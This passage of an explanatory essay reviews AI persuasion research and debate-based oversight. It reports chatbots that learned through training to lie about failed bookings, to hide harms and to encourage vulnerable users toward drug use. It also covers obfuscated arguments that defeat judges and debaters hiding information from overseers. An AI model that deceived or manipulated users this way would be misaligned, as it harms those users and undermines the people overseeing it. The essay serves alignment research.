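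In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling. In another, users asked whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking, and the chatbot learned to leave out the bad consequences. The model had ordinary safety training and at first behaved well almost everywhere, but it picked up these habits within a few rounds.

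Williams and colleagues then made only some users exploitable. In conversations that resembled therapy, the exploitable users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging things like drug use, and the others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while still giving everyone else good advice. The root in the councillor's tree had to ask for a description of her habits, but this chatbot learned through training to use clues about its users without anyone asking for a description.

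Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed nothing unusual because the chatbot treated most users well. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

These results are good evidence about the effects of training on exploitable feedback, but they don't show how many real people would give such feedback. The clues were also fairly plain, since Williams and colleagues had the vulnerable users' backgrounds written to suggest that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

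### Picking the best of twelve drafts

The councillor's tree picked the argument with the highest predicted score and involved no training. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested nearly the same procedure on real people. Their three experiments involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the AI wrote at least 12 drafts, or 20 in the last experiment, and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive.

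Selecting answers this way raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points for openly available models that had received only basic conversational training. A small model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which matched that of a much larger commercial model. For commercial models, selection made no difference in one experiment (−0.08 points) and a small difference in the next (+0.80). Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that heavily trained models write drafts too similar for selection to have much effect.

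A simple formula shows why this would matter. Suppose the effects of the drafts follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the predictions have a correlation of r with the real effects. Choosing the draft with the highest prediction out of N then gains, on average,

r × σ × m(N)

where m(N) is how many standard deviations the largest of N random draws lies above the mean. For 12 drafts m is about 1.6, for 20 it is about 1.9, and for a million it is about 4.9. If the drafts are nearly identical, σ is close to zero and no number of them helps. Even with varied drafts, a million gain only about three times as much as 12, so the 2.3 points would become roughly 7. That assumes the predictions remain as reliable for extreme drafts as for ordinary ones, which is doubtful.

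This is far less dramatic than the earlier calculation for the 95% reviewer, but it measures average persuasiveness, which can rise only modestly even when there is a high chance that at least one draft exploits a particular reader's weakness. The weak results with commercial models add to the doubts about treating candidates as independent when one model writes them all.

Some related methods had little or no effect. Giving the AI information about the person, such as their age, politics and reasons for their opinion, added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. This suggests that the tree's description of the councillor may matter less than it seemed, although nobody gave these models a description of how people check arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The gain was 0.26 points, too small to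 distinguish from zero. Distillation would similarly train a model on the tree's winning arguments, so this is some evidence that a model doesn't easily become more persuasive by imitating selected examples.

A smaller experiment in *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions* (2024) had a model assess its own argument and rewrite it if it seemed unpersuasive. This worked no better than telling the model at the start what persuasive arguments contain, though another AI model, not a person, judged the persuasiveness.

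Selection can find the arguments that move people, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how varied the candidates are and how well the system predicts reactions. Hackenburg and colleagues chose only among drafts written to the same instructions, but expected that choosing among drafts written to different instructions would work better. A tree that instructs many nodes to write different kinds of argument would have such drafts to choose from.

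### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims from these conversations. The model's ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. The table shows how some changes affected persuasion and accuracy.

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
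|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best draft (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | no clear change | +4.9 points |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Telling a model to use made-up information | no clear change | −2.5 points |

Choosing the most convincing draft lowered accuracy slightly. The largest drop came from a change in the developer's own training of GPT-4o, which probably altered much else about the model. Prompts also affected accuracy. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies, but only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% with the others.

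The last row of the table suggests that being false doesn't make a claim more persuasive. Persuasion rose with the total number of factual claims in a conversation, true or false. Once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for that total, extra inaccurate claims gave no further advantage. Inaccuracy therefore looks like a by-product of making more claims. With settings combined to maximize persuasion, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation instead of the usual 5.6, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate instead of 16.0%. That is roughly 16 accurate and 7 inaccurate claims, compared with about 5 and 1 in the average conversation.

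Similarly, in the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could barely tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so persuasive power doesn't have to come with more errors.

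A tree that searches for convincing arguments therefore doesn't particularly select for false ones, but the reader's reaction does little to filter them out. This fits philosophical accounts that treat manipulation as carelessness about reasons better than those that require trickery. It also suggests that honest nodes could remove much of this particular problem, because a node that checks its facts before reporting them would give the root fewer false claims to choose from.

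### Misleading with true statements

Honest nodes would do less to prevent a case like the councillor's two pages, which is true but one-sided. A fact-checker who scored the pages claim by claim, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in their experiments, would find no errors. The small loss of accuracy they measured therefore doesn't show how often selection favours such a case.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) comes closer. It uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit, which is speech that disregards whether it is true, and tests AI output for empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, as the five well-chosen cities do. The tests include 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of AI assistant. Training with RLHF significantly increased bullshit overall. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering also increased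 some forms, especially empty rhetoric and paltering. This is discouraging for a method meant to keep answers honest by breaking the reasoning into steps, although a single model did all the steps in these tests, and an amplification tree would give them to separate nodes.

The older experiments also show signs of selective use of evidence, though nobody designed the training to produce it. Wen and colleagues' model quoted real passages that supported the wrong answer, and the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues left out the drawbacks of smoking. But the real passages appeared among fabricated quotations in a flawed setup, and the users persuaded by the omissions were simulated. The evidence that selection favours misleading answers is therefore weakest for the case that matters most here, where every statement is true and the reader is a real person.

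### Several agents writing one argument

A few systems divide persuasive writing among several agents. *Persuasion Games using Large Language Models* (2024) describes a sales assistant made of four agents. One writes to the customer, while the others classify the customer's emotions and resistance, look up useful facts and choose a persuasion strategy. This setup is very close to the councillor's four questions, except that its designers built every part for selling. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* reports one experiment in which an ordinary AI debater matched human-written arguments, while a version that worked in several steps beat them by nearly 20 percentage points. That version used both personalisation and fabricated statistics, so the gain can't be credited to the division of labour alone.

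Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*. They collected 192 written debates between 13 students and three AI models about the role of government. Each model took part in three versions. In the first, a single agent wrote the replies. In the second, one agent worked out which kinds of reply the rules allowed, others proposed sentences, and another picked the most persuasive set. The third added a database of political arguments.

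Online readers compared excerpts and said which debater had argued more persuasively. Separately, a formal system recorded a win for a debater when the opponent conceded or withdrew their original claim. Robinson and colleagues converted both sets of results into scores from 0 for the worst debater to 1 for the best.

| Model | Readers: one agent | Readers: several agents | Readers: several agents and database | Formal: one agent | Formal: several agents | Formal: several agents and database |
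|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Grok-3 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Readers ranked all nine AI versions above every student, but a student came first in the formal ranking. Robinson and colleagues write that the extra agents and the database consistently made the models more persuasive to readers. Their scores don't quite support this, because adding agents without the database helped Grok-3, made almost no difference to Mistral Medium and hurt GPT-4o. As the worry predicts, the versions of all three models with both additions impressed readers more than the single-agent versions but did worse in the formal ranking.

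That pattern is only suggestive, because Robinson and colleagues ran no significance tests and used a single debate topic. The formal ranking is also a poor measure of whether an argument is sound, because each AI debater's own system determined whether it had conceded. A model that never conceded could avoid losing however bad its case was.

These systems also differ from the tree in that their agents were all told to persuade. The models that learned to mislead without such an instruction were single models, and they learned it over many rounds of training. None of these experiments tested the tree version of the worry, which would require giving honest assistants neutral subquestions, having a root rank their answers by how convincing they were, and measuring whether the result misled a real reader. The closest research may be on debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to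 More Truthful Answers* (2024), a model also writes many drafts and keeps the one predicted to be most persuasive, but an opponent then gets to answer it.

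## Does debate between two AIs face the same problem?

Debate is a method for training AI systems that know more than the people who judge them, and its main idea is to give each system an opponent who answers back. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) after trying to understand amplification better. Two AI systems, usually copies of the same model, receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human judge picks the winner. The judge's instruction might be "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One side's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from covering up the other's mistakes.

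Neither debater has to defend a false answer, and both may give the same one. Suppose the councillor asks whether congestion charges have a lasting effect. Alice, the first debater, says yes and describes five cities where traffic stayed down. Bob replies that twenty cities have reported and that traffic crept back in twelve of them. If the judge follows this, Alice loses, and over many rounds of training she should learn that starting with the true answer is safer. This depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

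### How a weak judge can settle a hard question

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100. There are 25, but the judge can only add numbers and check whether a single number is prime. Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half, and answers 15 up to 50 and 11 above it. Bob knows that the 11 should be 10, so he challenges it. Alice splits that range, Bob again picks the half with the error, and they continue until they reach a single number. Alice then has to claim that a number such as 91 is prime, and the judge sees that it is 7 × 13. This takes at most seven splits for 100 numbers and 20 for a million.

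The judge follows only one path through a huge tree of possible arguments. She can rely on it because Bob had a strong incentive to lead her to any mistake Alice made. Similarly, an amateur can judge two professional Go players by watching a game and counting the score at the end.

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, makes this more precise. Alice can win a debate about the question q if

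∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

where H is the judge's verdict and 1 means that Alice wins. In words, Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has a further statement x₂, and so on, until the judge sides with her. With no statements at all, the judge can settle only the questions she can work out for herself. With one statement, she can settle questions whose answers she can check once somebody shows them to her, a class called NP. If the number of statements can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows in that way, however long it takes. The time the judge spends also grows only as a fixed power of the question's length.

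An amplification tree can in theory solve the same class of problems, because PSPACE also includes calculations that repeatedly split into parts. Both results assume AI systems with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues offer the theorem as an analogy and list several ways human judges might fall short of it.

### Persuasion with and without an opponent

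Training for debate explicitly rewards Alice for convincing the judge. Irving and colleagues admit that this sounds like training for deception. They considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but nobody has a definition of honesty to write into the rules, and two debaters with a shared reward could tell the same consistent lie. They kept the debaters in competition so that Bob is rewarded for exposing Alice's deception.

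No node in the councillor's tree needed to try to convince anyone, but no node gained anything by objecting either, so nobody would have asked how the five cities were chosen unless the root had thought of it. Irving and colleagues similarly write that ordinary amplification relies on a human, or a model that imitates one, to ask the questions that would reveal a false answer, while debate trains an opponent to find the weak point. They suggest bringing the two methods closer by training the part of the tree that asks questions to look for inconsistencies in the answers.

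The opponent also sees more than a node does. In the comments on *AI safety via market making*, a related proposal by Hubinger, one participant described a tree whose questions go in a circle. A node receives the question "what is 100 + 100?" and asks a second node for 2 × 100. The second node asks a third for 100 + 100. The third has no budget left for further questions, so it guesses 150, and the other two return that as their answer. Each step is a reasonable way to split the question, but no node can tell that the question has been repeated. In a debate, Bob can see the whole path, so he can point out the circle if it is short enough to fit in the debate's record.

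Debate should therefore handle one-sided evidence well, as long as Bob knows about the missing cities and the judge can understand why they matter. The same goes for a false premise or a bad inference that Bob can find. He can help less when the judge has a weakness that no reply can correct.

The judge's weaknesses matter most when they favor only the false answer. Suppose the true answer deserves a 6 from the judge and the false one a 4. If she gives 3 extra points to anyone who tells a vivid story, both sides will tell one, and the true answer still wins by 9 to 7. If she gives the 3 points only to the false answer, because it fits what she already believes, the false answer wins by 7 to 6 unless Bob talks her out of the bias. Even when the biases cancel out, the winning argument owes part of its appeal to a weakness in the judge. Debate may then select the right answer without producing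 an argument that the councillor ought to find convincing.

Irving and colleagues expect good debaters to try to influence the judge's "belief bias", her tendency to judge arguments by whether she already agrees with them. This would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to increase, and do harm otherwise. The researchers also worry that a debate may rest on concepts the judge doesn't know, or be too long for her to follow even if she can check each step. Developers could detect one kind of failure by asking for her opinion after every statement and checking whether, near the end of the debate, she still changes sides each time somebody speaks.

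Their own small experiment shows how true evidence can still mislead when the honest side can't show what is missing. Two programs argued about which handwritten digit was in a picture, and they could show only a few of its real pixels to the judge, a third program. The honest program usually won, although the liar chose its pixels to mislead. When the liar won, it had usually passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9. The programs could reveal only pixels that contained part of the digit, so the honest one couldn't show a gap where an 8 would have had a line.

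### Rules against evasion

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe testing debate with human debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and steered attention away from the weak parts of their case. The researchers therefore required each side to set out separate claims, let the opponent object, and continued the debate on one disputed claim at a time.

This created a problem much like the councillor's two pages. A dishonest debater could mislead with a set of claims that were all true, leaving the honest debater no false claim to dispute. Barnes and Christiano added a question to every round, asking which answer is better given everything both sides have said. Bob can now accept all five of Alice's cities and argue that they don't support her conclusion, because she left out the others. Barnes and Christiano also stopped asking whether a claim is true and instead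 asked which of two answers is better, because the truth of a loosely worded claim often depends on interpretation.

Dishonest debaters could also avoid refutation by being ambiguous. Alice might say that her five cities are "comparable" to the councillor's and decide what she meant only after hearing Bob's objection. Under cross-examination, the system saves a copy of Alice when she makes the statement. Bob can later question this copy, which doesn't know what was said afterwards. If the copy says that the cities have similar populations and Alice now says that she meant their bus networks, Bob can show the judge the contradiction. To avoid this, Alice has to settle on a meaning in advance, which Bob can then attack. A tree could also save copies of its nodes, but somebody would still need a reason to question them.

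The scoring also rewarded overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. Bob says 98%, while Alice says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever was closer, Alice wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano changed the scoring to measure how much better one side's probabilities predicted the outcome. With logarithmic scoring, Bob loses about 0.02 points in each of the 98 cases where the claim is true but gains about 5.3 in each of the two where it is false, so he comes out well ahead overall.

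### A flaw that nobody can find

None of these rules helps if Bob knows that Alice is wrong but can't find her mistake. Suppose she argues that a congestion charge will pay for itself, using 1,024 small claims about drivers, cameras, fines and so on. The conclusion follows only if all of them are true, and one is false. Bob has studied many similar schemes and knows that this one will lose money, but he can't tell from them which claim is false. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

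The judge could check 20 of the claims at random, but the chance of including the false one is only about 2%. If all 20 turn out to be true, a judge who started at even odds should be only about 50.5% confident that Alice's argument is sound. To have a 95% chance of finding the error, the judge would have to check 973 claims, almost the whole argument.

Barnes and Christiano show how to construct such an argument for any false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that, as far as anyone can tell, is equally likely to be true or false. She then makes two claims:

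1. A
2. A ⇒ F

The second claim means "if A, then F", which in formal logic is false only when A is true and F is false. So exactly one of the two claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false, and finding it requires knowing whether A is true. Alice can defend each claim with another pair built in the same way from a new statement. The number of claims doubles each round, but only one is false at each level. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, and to find the false one Bob would need to know whether each of ten statements in a row was true.

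Barnes and Christiano found similar arguments in debates about physics questions, where nobody used formal logic. The dishonest debater repeatedly chose a plausible claim that was about 50% likely to be true if the answer was wrong, and built on it. The judge can't just reject long arguments that need every part to be right, because honest arguments often need that too. Bob might have good reason to suspect Alice's approach, but if the reason is an intuition from years of work on such problems, he may not be able to explain it to a judge without that experience.

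Barnes and Christiano think the problem also limits amplification. A reply below their post briefly explains that the equivalent in a tree is to split a question into parts that include some the model can't answer. The result may look the same as one from a tree that split the question well and answered every part correctly, and telling them apart may require unpacking the whole tree. An overseer who rates the final answer can't do that, since the tree is meant to spare her that work.

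A tree that searches for convincing arguments can favour obfuscated ones even if no agent intends to hide anything. If the conclusion is false and the root discards every draft in which a checker finds an error, the remaining drafts are those whose errors are hardest to find.

Random checks are still useful when an argument is short enough for someone to check most of it, or when its conclusion can survive a few mistakes. Suppose Alice's conclusion could be wrong only if at least a tenth of her claims were false. If it is wrong, 20 random checks have about an 88% chance of finding a false claim. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments this short or this robust.

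### Making the persuader find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem by changing what each side has to do. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true, instead of having to pick out the false one. Alice then has to say which probability is wrong and whether it is too high or too low. The further off it was, the larger her reward.

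Suppose Alice splits a false claim into four parts, one of them false, and neither side can tell which. Bob gives each part a 75% chance of being true. He can still maintain that the whole claim is false by saying that exactly one part is wrong. Alice then picks a part to challenge. It is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate was 25 percentage points too low. If she splits that part in the same way, his error in the next round is at most about 6 points, and after five rounds it is about a tenth of a point, so Alice gains very little from an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

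At each stage, the rules also compare Bob's new probabilities with the probability he gave the claim Alice just split. If they are inconsistent and Alice correctly predicts the direction of the difference, she gains. In the last round, a human answers a small question directly. The rewards grow each round, so an honest Alice who eventually catches Bob in an error makes up for anything she lost earlier.

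The guarantee is that an honest prover who can split her claim suitably will win on average whatever the estimator does, and that a dishonest prover can't do well on average across many questions. The second part holds because, for any fixed strategy the dishonest prover uses, some estimator can keep her reward low with only moderately more computation. Each additional part in a split multiplies that extra computation by eight, so each claim has to be split into only a few parts.

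A suitable split has to be stable, meaning that small errors about the parts don't change the verdict on the whole. Suppose each part has at most a probability ε of differing from the truth. The argument is ρ-stable if

P(the verdict changes) ≤ ρ × ε

and the smaller ρ is, the sturdier the argument. Take the claim that traffic crept back in more than half of the twenty cities, supported by twelve reports. The verdict changes if two of the twelve are wrong, since ten is not more than half. The worst case is an error in two reports picked at random, which gives each report a one in six chance of being wrong and always changes the verdict, so ρ is 6. With only eleven supporting reports, a single error would be enough and ρ would be 11. For an argument that fails if any one part fails, ρ is simply the number of parts.

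If no stable argument is available, the protocol rejects true conclusions along with false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish an honest fragile argument from a dishonest one. They suggest that machine-checked proofs might suit mathematics better, since one wrong step can invalidate a whole argument, and that debate might be kept for scientific and legal questions where many pieces of uncertain evidence support the same conclusion. Their original preprint had an error in the main theorem, which they corrected in a version dated July 2026 by changing the definition of stability.

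### What newer proofs ask of the judge

Two papers from 2026 examine how little a judge needs to check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. If the answer depends on a calculation with about a million steps (2²⁰), Alice writes down the result of every step and Bob names one he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's 20-bit reference to the step, the step's result and its two inputs, which total 23 bits. Two pages of prose leave much more room for misleading her. But the proof doesn't address obfuscated arguments, because it assumes all-powerful debaters, which means Bob can always find the error.

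*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) does address them, with a simpler protocol for the same kind of stable problem that prover-estimator debate can handle. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. If the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, Bob shows this and wins immediately. Otherwise he picks one part at random, giving more weight to parts that matter more, and they repeat the process on it. In the example of the twelve city reports, at least two are wrong if Alice's overall claim is false, so Bob has at least a one in six chance of picking a wrong one, even if he doesn't know which they are.

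After d rounds, the chance of catching a false claim is at least

1 ÷ ρᵈ

Suppose each claim has 99 parts, ρ is 4 and there are three rounds. The full tree has 970,299 parts at the bottom, but a single debate catches a lie at least one time in 64, so about 190 debates are enough for a 95% chance of catching it. This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the earlier one holds only on average. Honesty is also the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, which should make training more stable.

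Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only ask human judges questions and receive their verdicts. Fragile arguments will therefore still take a lot of work to check unless researchers find another way to use human judgement.

However, the proof requires a rule for combining the parts, and a human must be able to tell whether the rule and the list of parts are suitable. If Alice offers only her five favourable cities, every part is true and Bob's random checks will never find a false one. Someone has to notice that five chosen cities can't settle the question. The councillor rarely asks how examples were chosen, so she may not make the judgment that the proof assumes she can make. Under the earlier rules, where the question is which answer is better, Bob would at least have a chance to raise the matter with her.

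### When the human answers are wrong

In these proofs, the answers at the bottom of the tree are correct by definition if they match human judgement. A protocol can therefore work perfectly and still confirm a mistake that people reliably make. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show where this matters in practice. Published by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, the sketch sets out what developers would have to establish before trusting an AI agent to do research inside an AI company without sabotaging it. Its argument rests on four claims:

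1. The agent has become good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. It won't become much less honest once it is in use.
4. Its work can tolerate some errors.

The claim that good debaters are mostly honest depends on human answers rewarding honesty. Having several judges vote can keep occasional mistakes from being a serious problem. But, as with attacks on nodes, voting doesn't help when all the judges make the same mistake, and training can teach the debaters which questions people reliably get wrong. Continued training, which is meant to keep the agent honest, has the same weakness because it would keep rewarding whatever the judges get wrong.

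Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their prover-estimator protocol leaves problems open, including systematic errors in human input and the possibility that debaters hide information in how they word the parts of an argument. They say the full safety case has many more gaps.

### Rewarding an AI for changing someone's mind

Hubinger's market-making proposal also relies on persuasion but gives the two models different jobs. One model predicts what a person will think about a question at the end of the process. The other, the adversary, looks for something to tell the person that will move their view as far as possible from the prediction. The predictor then makes a new prediction, and the two models repeat these steps until the predictions stop changing. Developers keep only the predictor.

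The name comes from prediction markets, where the price of a bet on a future event reflects how likely traders think the event is. Someone who could influence the event would profit by betting and then making the price move, so a steady price would suggest that nobody could move it further. Similarly, Hubinger hopes that a steady prediction will show what the person would believe after hearing every argument that could sway them. He thinks this is better than debate, which tests only the best arguments for the two most convincing positions.

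The adversary must care only about its next statement. Katja Grace had earlier suggested buying the truth from a liar by paying them whenever their information changes your mind. Christiano concluded that this wouldn't work, because a far-sighted liar would release the information in tiny pieces to collect more payments. For example, take the twenty city reports, each of which doubles or halves the councillor's odds, and suppose the liar earns a pound for every percentage point by which her belief moves. Showing her all twenty at once moves her belief from 50% to about 6%, which earns the liar £44. If the liar instead alternates favourable and unfavourable reports for as long as possible, her belief swings between 50% and 67% sixteen times before it falls, and the liar earns about £311.

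Every report is true and she eventually reaches the right conclusion, but she would have been misled if she had voted after the fifteenth report. Hubinger wants to train the adversary to be myopic, so that it seeks the largest change it can make now and has no reason to save anything for later. He proposes using the predictor to help people check that the adversary stays myopic. He sees this requirement as an advantage because he thinks it is easier to detect whether a system plans ahead at all than how far ahead it plans. But he acknowledges that nobody knows whether the training would work.

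A myopic adversary could still use a misleading argument. A commenter imagined a person who wants to know the sum of 100 numbers. The adversary says it picked two at random, 20 and 30, so the sum should be about 2,500. In fact it picked two of the largest, and the real sum is about 1,000. If the argument shifts the person's estimate even slightly, the adversary has a reason to make it.

Hubinger replied that the adversary would gain nothing in the long run if some later argument could undo the effect. The commenter doubted that the process would settle, since there might always be something to say that would move the person away from the truth again. Another objection was that a debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better, while the person here has to reach the right conclusion from whatever the adversary says. In the councillor's case, Hubinger's answer depends on whether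 a later argument can get her to ask how the sample was chosen.

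## What have experiments with debate and step-by-step judging found?

Researchers have tested how much an opponent helps a judge. The judge, who is a person or a weaker AI model, gets a question with a known answer and arguments from a stronger model. These experiments often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer the researchers assigned, whether right or wrong. Of the arrangements tested, consultancy is the closest to a tree that must justify a fixed conclusion.

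### One adviser or two opponents

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of debate and consultancy with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a development in science or technology that few people follow, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, and chose again. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only explored the idea. In a debate, two copies of the model each had three turns of at most 100 words. In a consultancy, one copy defended its assigned statement and answered the participant's questions.

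Readers of a debate went from 41% correct to 58%, while people with a lone adviser went from 51% to 49% and became more confident. Part of the debate readers' rise could be a return to the average, because they began below the 50% expected from guessing. There were about 92 of them, judging from the percentages, and if all had guessed, they would have reached 58% about one time in eleven. But two more groups read debates before discussing them, and the reading alone took one from 52% to 63% and the other from 50% to 54%. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, so giving the adviser an opponent probably did help.

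Some arithmetic shows why consultancy does so badly. Suppose the adviser defends the wrong answer half the time, and the judge accepts its answer with probability b whether it is right or wrong. Her accuracy is then

0.5 × b + 0.5 × (1 − b) = 0.5

so it makes no difference how much she trusts the adviser. She can beat a coin toss only by accepting true answers more often than false ones, and an adviser with a false answer is trying to prevent exactly that. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researcher Julian Michael said that the AI judge in an earlier study had believed the lone adviser about 90% of the time. Michael and colleagues had also tested human advisers in 2023, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* attributes many of the judges' errors in that experiment to advisers who obscured the relevant evidence.

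Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, object that forcing an adviser to defend an answer it wouldn't endorse makes consultancy artificially weak, so they let the adviser work out its own answer first. One of their models solved 74% of its programming problems, so a judge who accepted all its answers would be right about 74% of the time. Their version is a fairer test of whether developers need debate, and it resembles a tree that reaches a verdict before explaining it. But a tree told to justify a congestion charge is much closer to the adviser with an assigned side.

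### Tactics that work for either side

The debaters in Carro and colleagues' study were copies of one model with the same rules, so neither had a built-in rhetorical advantage. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, deliberately gave one side such an advantage. They turned four detective stories into debates in which one AI accused the real culprit, another accused an innocent suspect, and both had to stick to the facts of the story. They then had one side's later speeches rewritten to be longer, to use impressive jargon, to include logical fallacies, or to fix the reader's attention on an early point.

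Each of 369 readers judged one debate. The rewriting raised the altered side's chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Liu and colleagues altered the two accusers equally often, so the tactics helped whichever side used them, whether or not it was right. The estimates for the four tactics ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

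Before showing the debates to people, Liu and colleagues tried them on six AI models. They regenerated an altered debate if it moved no model's verdict towards the altered side, or moved any verdict away from it. The councillor's tree similarly used predicted reactions to choose an argument for a real reader. The study had no unscreened debates for comparison, so it can't show how much the screening contributed.

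A tactic's effect may cancel out if both sides use it, but readers were poor at protecting themselves. Only 30% could say afterwards which side had used a tactic. Those readers chose that side 48% of the time, while the others chose it 63% of the time.

Readers identified the culprit only about half the time, even though every fact was supposed to come from the story and an opponent answered each accusation. Liu and colleagues made the task hard on purpose by choosing the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had found most suspicious. Readers were right more often when the culprit's accuser spoke first (63% against 41%), but the speaking order was fixed for each story, so the difference could equally come from the stories.

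### What the judge can see

Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether debate helps, partly because some judges could read the evidence and others couldn't. Several used questions about long stories. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that exchanges of one or two turns didn't significantly help people answer. In 2023, Michael and colleagues gave human debaters a story that the judge could see only through quotations, and debate worked better than consultancy. In 2024, Khan and colleagues hid the story in the same way but used AI debaters. They found that debate helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

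Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested weak AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Elasky and colleagues, who reviewed these studies, suggest that some of the earlier gains came from retrieving evidence rather than from checking it better.

A judge who can't see the story learns something from every genuine quotation, and two debaters with opposite aims are likely to show her more of the story than one adviser would. The councillor hasn't seen the city reports either, so an opponent who quoted the unfavourable ones might help her just as much, as long as somebody made sure the quotations were real.

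When nothing is hidden from the judge, an opponent has to help check an answer the judge can already see. Elasky and colleagues studied when this works. A model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and the same model then acted as a critic, saying whether it agreed. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The table compares this setup with an adviser that defends its own solution without a critic. The score weights the judge's accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions equally. The last two columns show how many of the judge's correct verdicts involved its own check of the solution.

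| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Checked, no critic | Checked, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

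In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two it wasn't, and the judges also checked less when a critic was present, often just summarising what each side had said. Five pairs are too few to separate these explanations. The first gain also fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions.

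Where the critic helped, judges accepted incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Letting the two sides reply to each other after the critic's first statement made no measurable difference. A tree could copy this with little extra compute by having one node criticise the finished argument and sending its objections to the reader.

### Stronger judges and larger panels

In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate helped AI judges much less consistently than it helped people. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The stronger models already knew most of the answers, so the debates could add little.

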